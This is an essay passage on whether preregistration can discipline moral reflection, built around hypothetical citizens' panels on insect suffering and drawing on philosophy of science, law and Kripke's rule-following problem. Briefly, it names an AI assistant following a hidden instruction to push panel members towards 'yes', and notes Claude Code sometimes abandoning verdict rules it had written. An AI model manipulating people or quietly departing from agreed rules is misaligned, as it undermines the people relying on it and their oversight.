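The panels can still be wrong about insects even if the clerks count every ballot correctly. Whether the organisers gain anything by following their plan depends on the purpose of a plan, which scientists disagree about. Some value preregistration because it keeps reported error rates accurate, others because a successful prediction deserves more trust than an explanation fitted afterwards. Others want readers to see what researchers planned, or think that writing a plan improves the study. Some of these reasons apply to ethics better than others.

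### Error rates and severe tests

Lakens and Mayo defend preregistration because it lets outsiders judge how severe a test was, meaning how likely the test was to fail a claim that is false. Mayo adds that a test can be severe even if the data suggested the hypothesis. On her blog, Error Statistics, she gives the example of police who have no suspect and search a full DNA database for a match with a crime-scene sample.

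Suppose the database holds a million people, all innocent. If an unrelated person matches once in a billion comparisons, the chance of any false match is about 0.1%, so a match is strong evidence. If an unrelated person matches once in a thousand, the search will produce about a thousand false matches. In both cases the police choose their hypothesis after seeing the data, and only the error rate differs. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* likewise argues that valid statistical inference does not require preregistration.

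Researchers therefore need a known error rate, and a plan is one way to get it. The organisers of the insect panels would struggle to get one by any route:

| What an error rate requires | Trial of a cold remedy | DNA search | Insect panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement of what to expect if the claim is false | Both groups recover equally fast | The samples differ | None, because a moral claim doesn't imply how people will vote |
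| The spread of results over many repetitions | Statisticians calculate it from the random assignment | Laboratories measure how often unrelated people match | Organisers could estimate it by convening many panels |
| Cases with known answers, to check the method | Simulated data with no effect | Samples from known people | Only questions that nearly everyone finds easy |

The last row is the subject of a long dispute. Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* describes critics who argue that nobody can calibrate intuitions the way laboratories calibrate instruments. If so, philosophers cannot rule out that their theories mainly reflect quirks of the human mind. Some moral questions do have agreed answers, such as Ronzoni and Valentini's example that torturing babies for fun is wrong. But almost any procedure would get that right, so the success would be little evidence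 of how well the procedure handles moral questions about insects.

The organisers could still learn something about their error rate by repeating the whole exercise many times, because disagreement between runs can show that a procedure is unreliable. If the question has one right answer and the view won 60% of the time, at least 40% of the verdicts would be wrong, whichever answer is right. But if the view won every time, the error rate could be 0% or 100%, so agreement between runs cannot show that the procedure is reliable.

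*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* defends the method against the related complaint that reflection fails to settle which theory to choose, arguing that the complaint assumes some way of choosing that doesn't depend on judgment. That is a fair reply to a sceptic who wants to abandon moral reflection, but it doesn't give the organisers an error rate.

Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, contrasts Mayo's conception of severity with that of the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper divided the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge by its probability given background knowledge alone. If a result is 90% likely given both and 10% likely given background knowledge alone, the severity is 9. If the second figure is 85%, the severity is only about 1.06. The researcher's motives don't enter the calculation, because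 Popper relied on other scientists to criticize biased work. Rubin concludes that preregistration doesn't help anyone evaluate severity in this sense.

Popper's measure is easier to apply to ethics in one respect, because it needs no long run of repetitions, but it still requires the hypothesis to make some evidence more likely. "Insect suffering deserves substantial weight" is a claim about what people ought to conclude, and it gives no probability that eight of fifteen citizens will conclude it.

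### What a moral theory could predict

Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if someone built the theory to fit it. Choi argues in *Preregistration and Predictivism* that every version of this view gives researchers a reason to preregister. Choi thinks such a reason is useful because the evidence that preregistration reduces false findings is still disputed.

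One version comes from the philosopher Patrick Maher. Someone tosses a coin 99 times. Peter correctly predicts every toss without seeing any, while Adel watches and writes down the results. Both then predict heads on the next toss. Peter is more believable, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method, whereas Adel has only recorded what happened. But Marc Lange pointed out that this difference in credibility disappears if the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, because then anyone can see the pattern.

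Hitzig and Stegenga (2020), in *The Problem of New Evidence*, make a similar distinction. If Joe says that a lottery is rigged in Mary's favour before she wins, he probably knows something, but if he says so only afterwards, he may just be a bad loser. It doesn't matter, though, whether someone called a coin fair before or after it landed heads 503 times in 1,000, because everyone understands how coins work. They conclude that a prediction matters most when its success suggests knowledge of a mechanism that others cannot see.

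Evidence known before a theory was developed can still support it. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit before Einstein developed general relativity, but it strongly supported his theory because he had not used it to build the theory. Choi adopts the distinction, common among philosophers, between evidence that was already known and evidence that was used to build the theory.

A moral theory might predict how people will vote. Suppose a campaigner who believes that insect suffering matters correctly forecasts that four panels will agree. The forecast shows that the campaigner understands citizens, or the briefings, but someone who thinks insect suffering is trivial could have made the same correct forecast.

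A better candidate is a person's own judgments about new cases. Suppose someone judges twenty cases involving animals and sets aside ten of them at random. She works out a principle from the remaining ten, and a friend checks whether it matches her judgments on the ten she set aside. If her principle has an exception for every awkward case, it will fit the first ten perfectly but may do little better than guessing on the rest. Guessing would match at least nine of her ten set-aside judgments only about 1% of the time. She may remember some of the cases she set aside, so testing the principle against another person's judgments would be cleaner.

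Cummins (1998) explains in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium* that a verified prediction seems to show that a theory has captured the general pattern in the observations, but that people trust the theory because they ultimately trust the observations. Likewise, a moral principle that correctly predicts a person's judgments has captured her moral sense. If she has a blind spot about insects, the principle will reproduce it in case after case.

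Choi also discusses the philosopher John Worrall's distinction between evidence that supports a whole theory and evidence that supports only one version of it. Philip Gosse tried to reconcile a young Earth with fossils that look millions of years old by proposing that God created the fossils as they are. The fossils give people who already believe in a young Earth a reason to accept Gosse's version, but they give nobody else a reason to believe in a young Earth. By contrast, John Adams inferred another planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and an astronomer then found Neptune. This supported Newton's theory itself, because Adams had not used the sighting of Neptune in his calculations.

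Moral reasoning can resemble either example. Someone who thinks that only animals with rich mental lives matter, and who sees nothing wrong with boiling silkworms, may set the required level of mental life just above a silkworm's. The judgment about silkworms helps to place the line but gives other people no reason to think that such a line exists. The closest moral parallel to Neptune would be a principle that someone formed while thinking about dogs. It would turn out to condemn a way of killing lobsters, which people would then find cruel for independent reasons. A dated plan would help only if readers suspected that the person had considered lobsters before forming the principle.

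Choi reports an argument by Finnur Dellsén that researchers who predict a result have a motive to tamper with data that threaten it, whereas researchers who explain data afterwards have much less of one. Choi replies that preregistration removes this disadvantage by restricting what researchers can do to the data. The reply works less well for a person reflecting alone, because the data are that person's own judgments, and a plan can't prevent a wish to have been right from influencing them. A reflection plan is probably better without a forecast of its conclusion, unless someone outside the reflection makes the forecast and keeps it private.

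### Showing readers what came first

Nosek and colleagues' main argument for preregistration is that it separates planned work from unplanned work. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* says that preregistration does this by reducing flexibility that researchers don't notice, though they still need judgment and humility when they report what happened. This argument doesn't depend on a null hypothesis or an error rate, so it applies almost unchanged to moral reflection. For example, if the organisers of a reflection procedure choose four panels out of six, a preregistered plan lets readers see whether they made that choice before or after the votes.

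Even someone reflecting alone could use a modest version of preregistration. In a 2014 blog post, Gelman distinguishes two things people call preregistration. One is a complete plan for collecting and analysing the data. The other is an announcement short enough for a tweet, which at least stops researchers from quietly dropping disappointing studies. Gelman thought he could make the announcement but not the complete plan in his own political science research, because he had noticed many of his most important results only after spending a long time with the data. Someone who tells a friend in February that they will spend March thinking about whether to eat animals has made the second kind of commitment.

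Donkin and Szollosi, in *Unpacking the Disagreement*, want researchers to be open about what they observed but consider it irrelevant when someone thought of an explanation. This seems right for moral arguments, because readers can weigh a philosopher's example for themselves, no matter when the philosopher thought of it. But readers cannot check the statement "four of the six panels endorsed the view" by thinking about it. They have to trust the procedure, and they would trust it less if they learned that this was the organisers' third set of panels. A record of what came first is therefore more useful when people are asked to defer to an outcome than when they can weigh the reasons themselves.

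### Planning as preparation

Writing a plan can also improve a study directly. Before testing a cold remedy, a researcher can simulate data in which it shortens colds by a day and run her planned analysis on them. If the analysis misses the effect she built in, she needs a better design. The organisers could do the same with invented ballots, and might then notice that they have no plan for missing votes.

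This benefit doesn't depend on commitment, because organisers who rehearsed with invented ballots and improved their plan would learn just as much if they never published it. *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, by Szollosi, Donkin and colleagues (2020), describes the claim that plans make people think harder as the weak argument for preregistration, and argues that there is little reason to expect better theories as a result. A rehearsal can likewise expose an ambiguous voting rule without giving anyone a better idea of why suffering matters.

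Preregistration also can't make up for a bad design. "If your study is crap, preregistration won't fix it," Gelman wrote about a study of whether women's political views change over the menstrual cycle. The study compared different women instead of following the same women over time, its measurements were noisy, and any real effect was probably small. Gelman argued that a significant result from such a study would almost certainly be a huge overestimate and would probably point in the wrong direction. Preregistering every step would have made the record honest, but the study would still have been uninformative.

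The counterpart is a bad reflection procedure that people follow faithfully. Suppose the briefing on insect pain is two pages long and omits the strongest experiments, while the briefing on farmers' livelihoods is forty pages long. The organisers could follow this plan exactly, keep full transcripts and count every vote correctly. The public might then trust the verdict more than it deserves, because compliance is easier to check than the quality of a briefing.

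### Weak theories and competing plans

Szollosi and colleagues make a more basic objection, arguing that a statistical test is informative only to the extent that its model matches the theory behind it, and that preregistration does little to improve a weak match. Donkin and Szollosi give the example of a correlation between two columns of unlabelled numbers. Even if the statistics are excellent, nobody knows where to expect the correlation again without a theory of what the columns measure. An essay on the Psychonomic Society's website likewise argues that psychologists need to develop theories before they preregister.

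The insect panels' votes have the same problem, because the plan doesn't explain what a vote measures. If votes measure public opinion, the organisers should have polled thousands of people. If they are evidence about what insects are owed, the voters' knowledge and independent thinking matter more than how many of them there are. If they express consent to a law, the people the law affects most may need a larger say. Each interpretation would justify a different plan, and a seven-item plan can't settle which is right.

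Donkin and Szollosi also argue that researchers can rigorously test an explanation they thought of after seeing the data, as long as it has implications beyond the facts it was meant to explain. Moral philosophers routinely do this when they check what else a narrowed principle would permit.

*Even those with strong theories should preregister their studies*, a talk at the 2025 SIPS psychology conference, accepts that a strong theory with clear predictions may in principle gain nothing from preregistration. But few people have the skill or time to tell whether a theory is strong, and the talk presents preregistration as part of the answer. Many citizens likewise lack the skill or time to judge arguments about insect minds. They can still check whether a public body kept to its plan, although this tests the body's honesty rather than the strength of the argument.

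Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, makes a different criticism that applies even to a perfect plan. Good journals are more likely to publish novel results, and results often depend on small design decisions. Experienced researchers can therefore register whichever sound design seems likely to produce a new answer, a practice Maziarz calls pre-hacking. For example, a drug company can enrol only the patients most likely to benefit. Researchers testing an antihistamine that causes dry mouth can compare it with a sugar pill or with a placebo that also dries the mouth. The drug may look less effective against the mouth-drying placebo, because more patients in the comparison group will believe they are taking the drug and report feeling better. Published studies will still contradict one another even if every team follows its plan.

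Maziarz argues from incentives and examples, and does not measure how often researchers choose designs this way. Registered reports should also weaken the incentive, since journals accept them before anyone knows whether the results are novel. But the argument transfers easily to public reflection. Suppose an animal charity and a farmers' union each convene six panels under their own registered plans and use the four-of-six rule. The charity presents the evidence for insect pain last, and each of its panels has a 60% chance of endorsing the view. The union presents farmers' livelihoods last, and each of its panels has a 40% chance. The view would win 54% of the time under the charity's plan and 18% under the union's. Both organisations could defend their order of briefings, and neither would have to break a rule.

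### Judgments and standards that change during reflection

Even with a good theory and a fair plan, moral reflection would differ from a scientific study in two ways. First, reflection can change its own evidence. If a thermometer shows 39 degrees, a doctor may later dismiss the reading as an instrument fault, but no theory of fever changes what it showed. In reflective equilibrium, the evidence consists of people's judgments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the process may transform the judgments they started with. Someone who once saw nothing wrong with boiling silkworms may end up horrified by it. People often reflect to find out whether they should change their minds.

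Reflection is a weak test of a moral principle if the person can always revise whichever judgment conflicts with it. The philosopher Ronald Giere, whom Choi quotes, similarly held that facts used to construct a model provide no evidence for it because they "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis".

One remedy is to list beforehand some judgments that no principle may overturn. A person might commit to rejecting any principle that permits torturing babies for fun. But choosing the list settles part of the outcome. Someone who protects the judgment that farmers may kill as many insects as they like rules out many answers before starting, and may later see that judgment as a prejudice.

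The other difference is that reflection may rightly change the standards people use to judge it. Suppose that on the second day, most members of one panel conclude that a human majority has no authority to decide how much weight insects deserve, because insects cannot vote or argue. Under item 7, the organisers must count this panel's votes like any others. Doing so would overrule the panel on a moral question it considered carefully, but treating the votes differently would mean abandoning the verdict rule after seeing where the discussion led.

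Researchers testing a cold remedy don't face this dilemma. They may find that a planned statistical test doesn't suit their data, which can justify departing from the plan, but data about colds cannot show that random assignment is the wrong way to test remedies. Scientific standards do change. Choi recalls that in the early twentieth century the statistician Gosset and others preferred matching the groups to assigning people at random. But statisticians argued over that question across many studies, and no single trial's result could settle it. In ethics, the same two days of discussion can change both the answer and people's idea of what makes an answer good.

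The organisers could limit the damage by reporting the result under the original rule and printing the panel's objection beside it. That would keep a promise to publish the verdict but leave open whether the public body should follow it.

### Whether there is anything to get right

Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, can reply that reflection does have a target. The panels could then be wrong about insects just as a laboratory can be wrong about the mass of an electron, although nobody can count the panels' errors. Ronzoni and Valentini treat intuitions as "potential reflections of an independent moral reality" and argue that reflective equilibrium allows for their uncertain status without relying on dubious metaphysics.

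Realism gives people a good reason to commit in advance. The wish for cheap food has no bearing on what insects are owed, so it should not influence which evidence people read or when they stop. But removing one bias helps only if it doesn't leave an opposite bias unchecked. If self-interest lowers support for the view by ten percentage points and a sentimental briefing raises it by ten, removing only the self-interest makes the result less accurate. Also, if the aim is truth, a plan is only a means to it, so a realist who discovers halfway through that a briefing misreports the research has a reason to correct it, whatever the plan says.

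Anti-realists deny that moral truth exists independently of people's attitudes, so they cannot defend a plan as a way of finding it. They can argue instead that commitment partly creates a person's values. Two friends who can't agree on a holiday may toss a coin. Their agreement to abide by the result gives them a reason to go to the chosen destination, even though the toss is no evidence that it is the better one. Similarly, someone might decide to stand by the result of a month's honest thought, and standing by it could become part of what that person values.

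This argument is most convincing when little matters except the agreement. It has trouble with badly designed plans, because committing to a biased procedure would create values as effectively as committing to a fair one. An anti-realist can answer that people also value fairness, but then which commitments count depends on a value they held before the commitment. The argument also lets accidents affect what people value. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations, agents with the same starting view could end up disagreeing because they encountered the cases in a different order. If following a plan fixed people's values completely, the order of the briefings would help determine those values.

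People can also be repelled by a conclusion they promised to accept. An anti-realist has no obvious reason to give the promise more authority than the repulsion, since both are attitudes of the same person. The promise gives the person some reason to accept the conclusion, but it can't settle the matter alone.

Another difficulty is that the 90 people on the panels can commit only themselves. Their agreement might settle what they will stand for, but the cricket farmer whose business the new law would close never took part. To explain to the farmer why the verdict applies to everyone, the public body would need an argument about democratic authority, whether or not anyone had written a plan.

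## The judgment needed to apply any fixed rule

Even if the public body persuades the cricket farmer that the verdict applies to everyone, people still have to decide what the plan's words mean in each situation. For example, the expanded item 4 disqualifies a panel if the AI assistant praises members' opinions too often. Suppose a member asks, "But surely insects can't feel pain?" and the assistant replies, "That's a good question." The assistant has praised a question, but the question contains an opinion, so a reviewer could defend either counting the reply as a breach or ignoring it.

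Interpretive discretion is the room for judgment that a written rule leaves to whoever applies it. Careful drafting reduces this discretion, as when the organisers replace "sycophantic" with a list of observable acts, but can't remove it. Work in the philosophy of law and of language helps to explain why.

### Vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words must have a core of settled meaning, or nobody could use them to communicate a rule. Around that core is a "penumbra" of debatable cases, and a judge who decides one of them has to consider what the rule ought to cover.

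This is a limited claim. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart was answering the legal realists. He thought they paid too much attention to the difficult cases that reach appeal courts and so underestimated how often legal rules give a clear answer.

Rules can be unclear in different ways. A law that only requires drivers to go at a "reasonable" speed may have no clear core. A rule that requires headlights after dark is clear at noon and midnight but doubtful at dusk, and its drafters can foresee the doubt and remove it by naming a time. Open texture, an idea Hart took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, is harder to deal with because even the most precise word can become doubtful when something unforeseen happens. J. L. Austin gave the example of a bird that meets every criterion for being a goldfinch and then explodes. People wouldn't know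 what to call it, and no drafter would have thought to cover it.

The best-known reply to Hart is that even his clear cases depend on more than the rule's words. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) argued that some cases look easy only because people already understand what the rule is for. He asked whether the park rule would stop local patriots from mounting a working army truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. He also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who has nodded off upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but isn't yet asleep. Fuller thought a judge could fine the second man and release the first without being unfaithful to the law.

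Schauer answers that the truck is a good example only because a truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought the rule applied. Words therefore carry meaning apart from a rule's purpose, and Fuller's examples show that a clear meaning can give a bad result. But people may correct some of those results without noticing. A Jotwell review of Schauer's article gives the example of a baby stroller, which is literally a vehicle, yet nobody worries that the rule excludes it. Hart later accepted that a legal system could use purpose to decide which cases are clear.

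A reflection plan can therefore fail because its wording is unclear when something unexpected happens, or because it is clear but leads to a result its writers would have hated.

### Rules for interpreting rules

The organisers could add a rule that defines "praise", but the words in the definition would need interpreting too. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a general version of this problem, and Saul Kripke gave it its most famous form in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out his argument. Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quaddition", which gives the same answers as addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so the answer should have been 5. The sceptic asks what makes it true that the person meant addition,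 since all their past sums fit both meanings.

The person might reply that they learned a general rule, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together. But the sceptic can interpret "counting" in an equally strange way. Any instruction for interpreting a rule is another rule, and the sceptic can raise the same doubt about it.

The argument doesn't give anyone a practical reason to doubt that the answer is 125. Kripke calls the sceptic's suggestion "absolutely wild", and the sceptic even grants that the person's memory and reasoning are perfect. The dispute is about whether any fact makes it true that the person meant one thing and not another. Kripke concludes that no such fact exists, but he rejects the conclusion that nobody means anything. According to *Rule Following*, an encyclopedia article, his solution relies on people's continuing practice of treating one another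 as meaning things by their words. He was also cautious about attributing the argument to Wittgenstein. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* quotes him describing it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke".

One main reply is that people can follow a rule without interpreting it. The regress starts only if every use of a rule needs an interpretation, and a person who has learned to add usually just adds. *The Legal Implications of Wittgenstein's Treatment of Rule Following in Philosophical Investigations* reports Dennis Patterson's point that Wittgenstein explicitly rejected the idea that grasping a rule means interpreting it. *Interpretation and Rule Following in Law* recounts how Andrei Marmor used Wittgenstein's remarks against Fuller to argue that easy cases need no interpretation.

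If this reply is right, a plan works when the people applying it share a practice, and more definitions do little to help if they don't. Two clerks will count 15 ballots the same way because they learned the same way of counting. But Bakker and colleagues' coders often disagreed about how many hypotheses a plan contained, and few people have shared training in deciding whether a chatbot has manipulated someone.

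### Words that carry a reflection plan

Reflection plans tend to rely on a few words that describe good reflection. Each has clear cases and doubtful ones.

| Word | Clear case | Doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| Better informed | A member learns that a briefing misreported an experiment | Someone reads a novel that contains no falsehoods and turns most of its readers into egoists |
| Considered judgment | A member votes calmly after two days of careful reading | A calm, well-read member has a brother who farms crickets |
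| Manipulated | The assistant follows a hidden instruction to push members towards "yes" | The assistant tells a true and very moving story |
| Endorse | A member votes yes and still defends the view a year later | A member votes yes on a condition |

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel would make her an egoist. Before reading it, she may regard it as brainwashing, but afterwards she would think it had shown her a better way of life. A plan that requires her to become "better informed" doesn't settle whether she should read the novel.

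The insect panels could easily face a case where it is unclear whether the assistant manipulated anyone. Suppose the organisers add a rule that they will replace any panel whose members the assistant manipulated. In the fourth panel, when the assistant reaches the evidence for pain on its list of topics, it describes accurately and in detail how one injured cricket behaves before workers freeze it. Four members who had leaned towards "no" change their minds, and the panel endorses the view by 9 votes to 6.

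An opponent would call the story an emotional appeal. A supporter would reply that the members already knew farms kill crickets but had never pictured it, so the story helped them understand. Carlsmith includes vivid imagination among the things that might improve a person's judgment. In one of his examples, a man is about to buy a $10,000 piano but would give the money to a malaria charity if he pictured the lives it could save.

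One possible test for manipulation is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. An equally vivid story about a bankrupt farmer might have moved the same four members in the other direction, which suggests that the storytelling mattered more than the facts about crickets. Carlsmith finds this test too simple. People become attached to whichever town they grew up in, and nobody calls that manipulation. Some manipulative messages may also work only because of their particular content.

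The word "endorse" can be ambiguous even after careful drafting. The rewritten item 5 defines a panel's endorsement as more than half of the valid final votes and excludes only blank ballots. The drafters considered blanks, ties and missing members, but not conditional votes. Suppose the clerks count 8 yes votes and 7 no votes, but one member who voted yes has written beside the box, "only if the farmers are compensated". If that vote is valid, the panel endorses the view. If it is invalid, the vote is tied 7 to 7 and the panel does not endorse it.

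Words can also change their meaning during reflection. In *Re-Engineering Contested Concepts*, Brun discusses John Rawls's suggestion that people who disagree about justice share one concept of it but interpret it differently. Brun finds this too static, because developing a theory can reveal that the original concept was ambiguous or inconsistent. One insect panel might decide that an animal suffers only if it has conscious feelings, while another decides that any animal that works to avoid injury suffers. If both panels vote that insects suffer, the organisers will count answers to two different questions together.

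The organisers could fix a definition of suffering, but careful reflection might show that it was a bad one. Brun thinks people may be able to understand one another with less than a shared definition, such as agreement on undisputed examples. Theorists of democracy can start by agreeing that Sweden is a democracy and North Korea isn't. The organisers could likewise fix a few examples (a scalded dog suffers, a dropped plate doesn't) and ask each panel to record what it took the word to mean.

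### What counts as an improvement

A reflection plan has to specify the conditions under which people's judgment deserves more trust than before. Carlsmith examines the view that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of that person would value it. A blow to the head can also change someone's values, so anyone who holds this view needs a way to tell idealisation from damage.

Giving a person complete information may not be a neutral choice. Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself, called "galaxy Joe", with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of reflected light, for reasons Carlsmith cannot understand, and says that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, but that doesn't tell him whether galaxy Joe has seen something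 precious or gone badly wrong.

He looks for a standard that could settle this and finds problems everywhere:

- Facts can correct some mistakes, as when someone cares about a robot dog because they think it is conscious. But facts alone don't determine how much weight to give simple principles against strong intuitions.
- People's present views about how to reflect may conflict. They may also be wrong. Someone who learns that their preferred method would make them give up something they cherish can reasonably doubt the method.
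- The views people would hold after idealisation lead in a circle. Someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might approve of the brainwashing, because it led them to pursue paperclips. Carlsmith calls this kind of self-approval "too cheap".

Adding more checks doesn't help. If ten copies of a person could think for a thousand years, a hundred copies could think for a billion, with more copies to check their work. Carlsmith finds that he can always imagine a better process, much as Kripke's sceptic can always question the next rule.

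Perhaps all reasonable procedures would eventually lead to similar conclusions. Freivogel's simulations of reflective equilibrium give this hope only limited support, but real people have far more information than those simple models include. Carlsmith also points out that vagueness is often harmless. There are bald people even though nobody can define exactly who counts as bald, and few of his possible idealised selves would want to fill the universe with helium. Even if those selves disagree, a person may have good reason to prefer their judgment to a hasty one.

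Lukas Gloor reaches a similar conclusion in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. He distinguishes pitfalls, which a good procedure could avoid at least in theory, from judgment calls, which every procedure requires. One pitfall is an argument that exploits a quirk of the human mind. He compares it to candy so delicious that people would give up all their other values for more of it.

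The judgment calls are harder because neither option is plainly wrong. Someone who reflects alone for years may become lonely, but friends would influence their views. Freedom from competition for status might make their thinking more honest, or it might cut it off from what motivates people in ordinary life. Putting the outside world on hold gives them time to think, but it removes the urgency that leads some people to moral commitments.

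The insect panels involve the same kinds of choice. The organisers could hold them in a quiet hotel or beside a working cricket farm. Members beside the farm would learn more about its smell and noise, but meeting the owner every morning might sway them. Neither place is neutral, so the organisers need to choose one and explain why. Gloor thinks that a person's values may be "under-defined", meaning that nothing about the person picks out a single correct set. He considers this acceptable if people knowingly accept the possibility, so the organisers should tell readers that another reasonable setting might have produced another verdict.

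### A procedure written as code

The strongest remedy for doubtful words is to have a computer follow exact instructions. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, attempted this for moral reflection as a whole. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's name for specifying a process that would arrive at the right values instead of listing them. Christiano's proposal works roughly as follows:

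1. Researchers record data about a person's brain, and a mathematical definition picks out a model of the person that fits the data.
2. The definition places this simulated person in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power. The person can build pleasant surroundings, create simulated colleagues and think for as long as necessary.
3. The process produces a number, and the AI acts so as to make that number as high as possible.

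The AI only has to reason about what the process would produce, not run it, much as people can be confident that the simulated person wouldn't reward torture. Christiano did not consider this an adequate way to control an AI, but he believed it was the first precisely specified goal that wasn't obviously terrible.

Nobody would need to interpret a phrase such as "better informed" to apply the definition, but people would still make many choices before using it. They would have to choose whom to simulate. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, one participant worried that a "village fool" would fail. Another imagined someone who goes mad with boredom or gives a wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the simulated person could first create a comfortable environment and a community to work with. Others answered that these early decisions might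 shape everything that followed, and that keeping the person's values from drifting was too hard for one individual. These judgments would still be needed, but the code would leave them to the simulated person.

Exact code can also describe the wrong thing. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) warns of this danger when researchers define a human as the shortest program that reproduces the human's behaviour. If the universe follows simple laws, that program might describe the whole universe and reveal nothing about the person in particular. Readers could follow every line of the definition and still not notice that it described the wrong thing.

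Another objection in the online discussion involves replacing the brain recording with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the recording but that nobody can feasibly reverse. The definition would still pick out the same person, because a search with unlimited computing power could recover the recording. But an AI with ordinary computing power could not tell from the formula that this person would object to torture. A rule can therefore be exact and still be useless to anyone who has to act on it.

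The insect panels could use a more modest version, a frozen AI model with frozen instructions. The model would read each panel's transcript and print either "manipulated" or "not manipulated", and a short program would then count the ballots of the panels that passed. If the organisers turn off randomness and don't change the software or hardware, the same transcript should always give the same answer. Claude Code sometimes abandoned the verdict rules it had written, which can't happen when a program applies the rule automatically.

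People would still choose the program. Organisers with four suitable models, three reasonable wordings of the instructions and two ways to format a transcript can build 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 programs. Each is consistent, but if even one gives a different final verdict from the others, organisers who can try all 24 on the transcripts can choose the verdict they prefer. They therefore need to choose the program before the panels meet. Even then, a model that readily flags manipulation will disqualify more panels than one that rarely does.

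People must also use judgment to prepare the model's inputs and interpret its output. Someone must decide whether the transcript includes a conversation over lunch, or how to record a sentence nobody could hear clearly. If the model prints "Not manipulated, although the story about the cricket was one-sided," someone must decide whether the qualification matters. Registered code for a statistical analysis has fewer of these problems because it takes in numbers and returns numbers whose meaning researchers largely agree on.

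The organisers must also decide what to do when the program is consistently wrong. Suppose it disqualifies a panel only because a member used the word "manipulated" in a joke. Everyone would call this a mistake, but they could recognise it only by relying on their own understanding of the word. Kripke made a similar point about the suggestion that "plus" means whatever an adding machine computes. A real machine can break down, and its operations alone don't determine what counts as a breakdown, because that depends on what its designer intended. Correcting the program would restore the discretion the organisers wanted to remove, but leaving it alone would mean disqualifying a panel because of a joke.

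### Partial remedies and their costs

Hart thought that legal rules are always open to exceptions that nobody can list in advance. Schauer disagrees, and in *On the Open Texture of Law* (2011) he argues that vague language doesn't force anyone to make exceptions to a rule. People who don't trust officials with the power to make exceptions can apply the rule as written and accept an occasional bad result. Organisers can likewise reduce discretion, give it to someone trustworthy or accept some bad results, and each of the following remedies combines these options differently.

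| Remedy | Doubtful case that the organisers could foresee | Unforeseen case | Clear wording with a bad result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial runs on invented cases | Exposes the doubt in time to redraft | No direct help | Exposes some bad results in time to redraft | Organisers may learn which wording favours their view |
| Recorded precedents | Later decisions match the first | Later decisions match the first | Repeats the bad result unless someone may overrule it | An early mistake spreads |
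| Named interpreter with no stake in the result | One person decides | One person decides | Helps only if the interpreter may depart from the wording | One person's opinions matter a great deal |
| Default for silence | Helps only if people agree that the plan is silent | Gives a quick answer, perhaps a poor one | Doesn't apply | The default may favour one side |

The organisers could hold a trial run by inventing 20 incidents and asking two reviewers to classify each one separately as manipulation or not. Where the reviewers disagree, the organisers could improve the wording and test it on new incidents. If the reviewers still disagree about one doubtful incident in five, and the real panels produce five such incidents, the chance of at least one disagreement is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Trial runs would therefore reduce the number of disputes, but disputes would still be likely. Trial runs also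 cannot prepare reviewers for kinds of incident that nobody foresaw.

Precedents make it harder to treat similar panels differently because of how they voted. If the interpreter allows the cricket story in the fourth panel, a similar story about a farmer in the fifth should also be allowed. But someone has to judge whether the stories are similar, and six panels would produce too few precedents to build up a shared practice. Common-law judges, who develop much of the law through their decisions, can change a rule when it leads to a poor result. If the organisers could do this after seeing the votes, they would lose much of the benefit of fixing the plan in advance.

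A named interpreter who doesn't know the votes addresses the main danger most directly. They might judge the cricket story badly, but they couldn't choose their decision to rescue a particular result. But it is hard to find someone with no stake in how society treats insects. A beekeeper, a vegan and someone who dislikes insects all have views that could affect what they count as manipulation. The organisers could ask each side to veto some candidates, although this might leave nobody who knows much about the subject.

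Defaults are easy to apply and predictable, but they are rarely neutral. The default "If the plan doesn't settle a matter, the ballots count as cast" helps whichever side benefits from a lax approach to the assistant's conduct. The opposite default, discarding any panel in doubt, gives opponents of the view a reason to raise doubts. A default also doesn't help with Fuller's truck, because the park rule already covers trucks. The organisers have to decide separately whether anyone may depart from clear wording.

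They could combine the remedies in an eighth item:

> Before the first panel meets, the organisers will publish 20 invented incidents and the interpreter's ruling on each. The clerks will keep all ballots sealed until the last panel has finished. If anyone doubts what this plan means in a particular case, the interpreter will rule on it and publish the reasons before the clerks count the votes. The interpreter will follow earlier rulings or explain why the new case differs. If the interpreter finds that the plan doesn't settle a matter, the ballots will count as cast. If the plan is clear but its result seems wrong, the interpreter will apply it and publish an objection beside the verdict.

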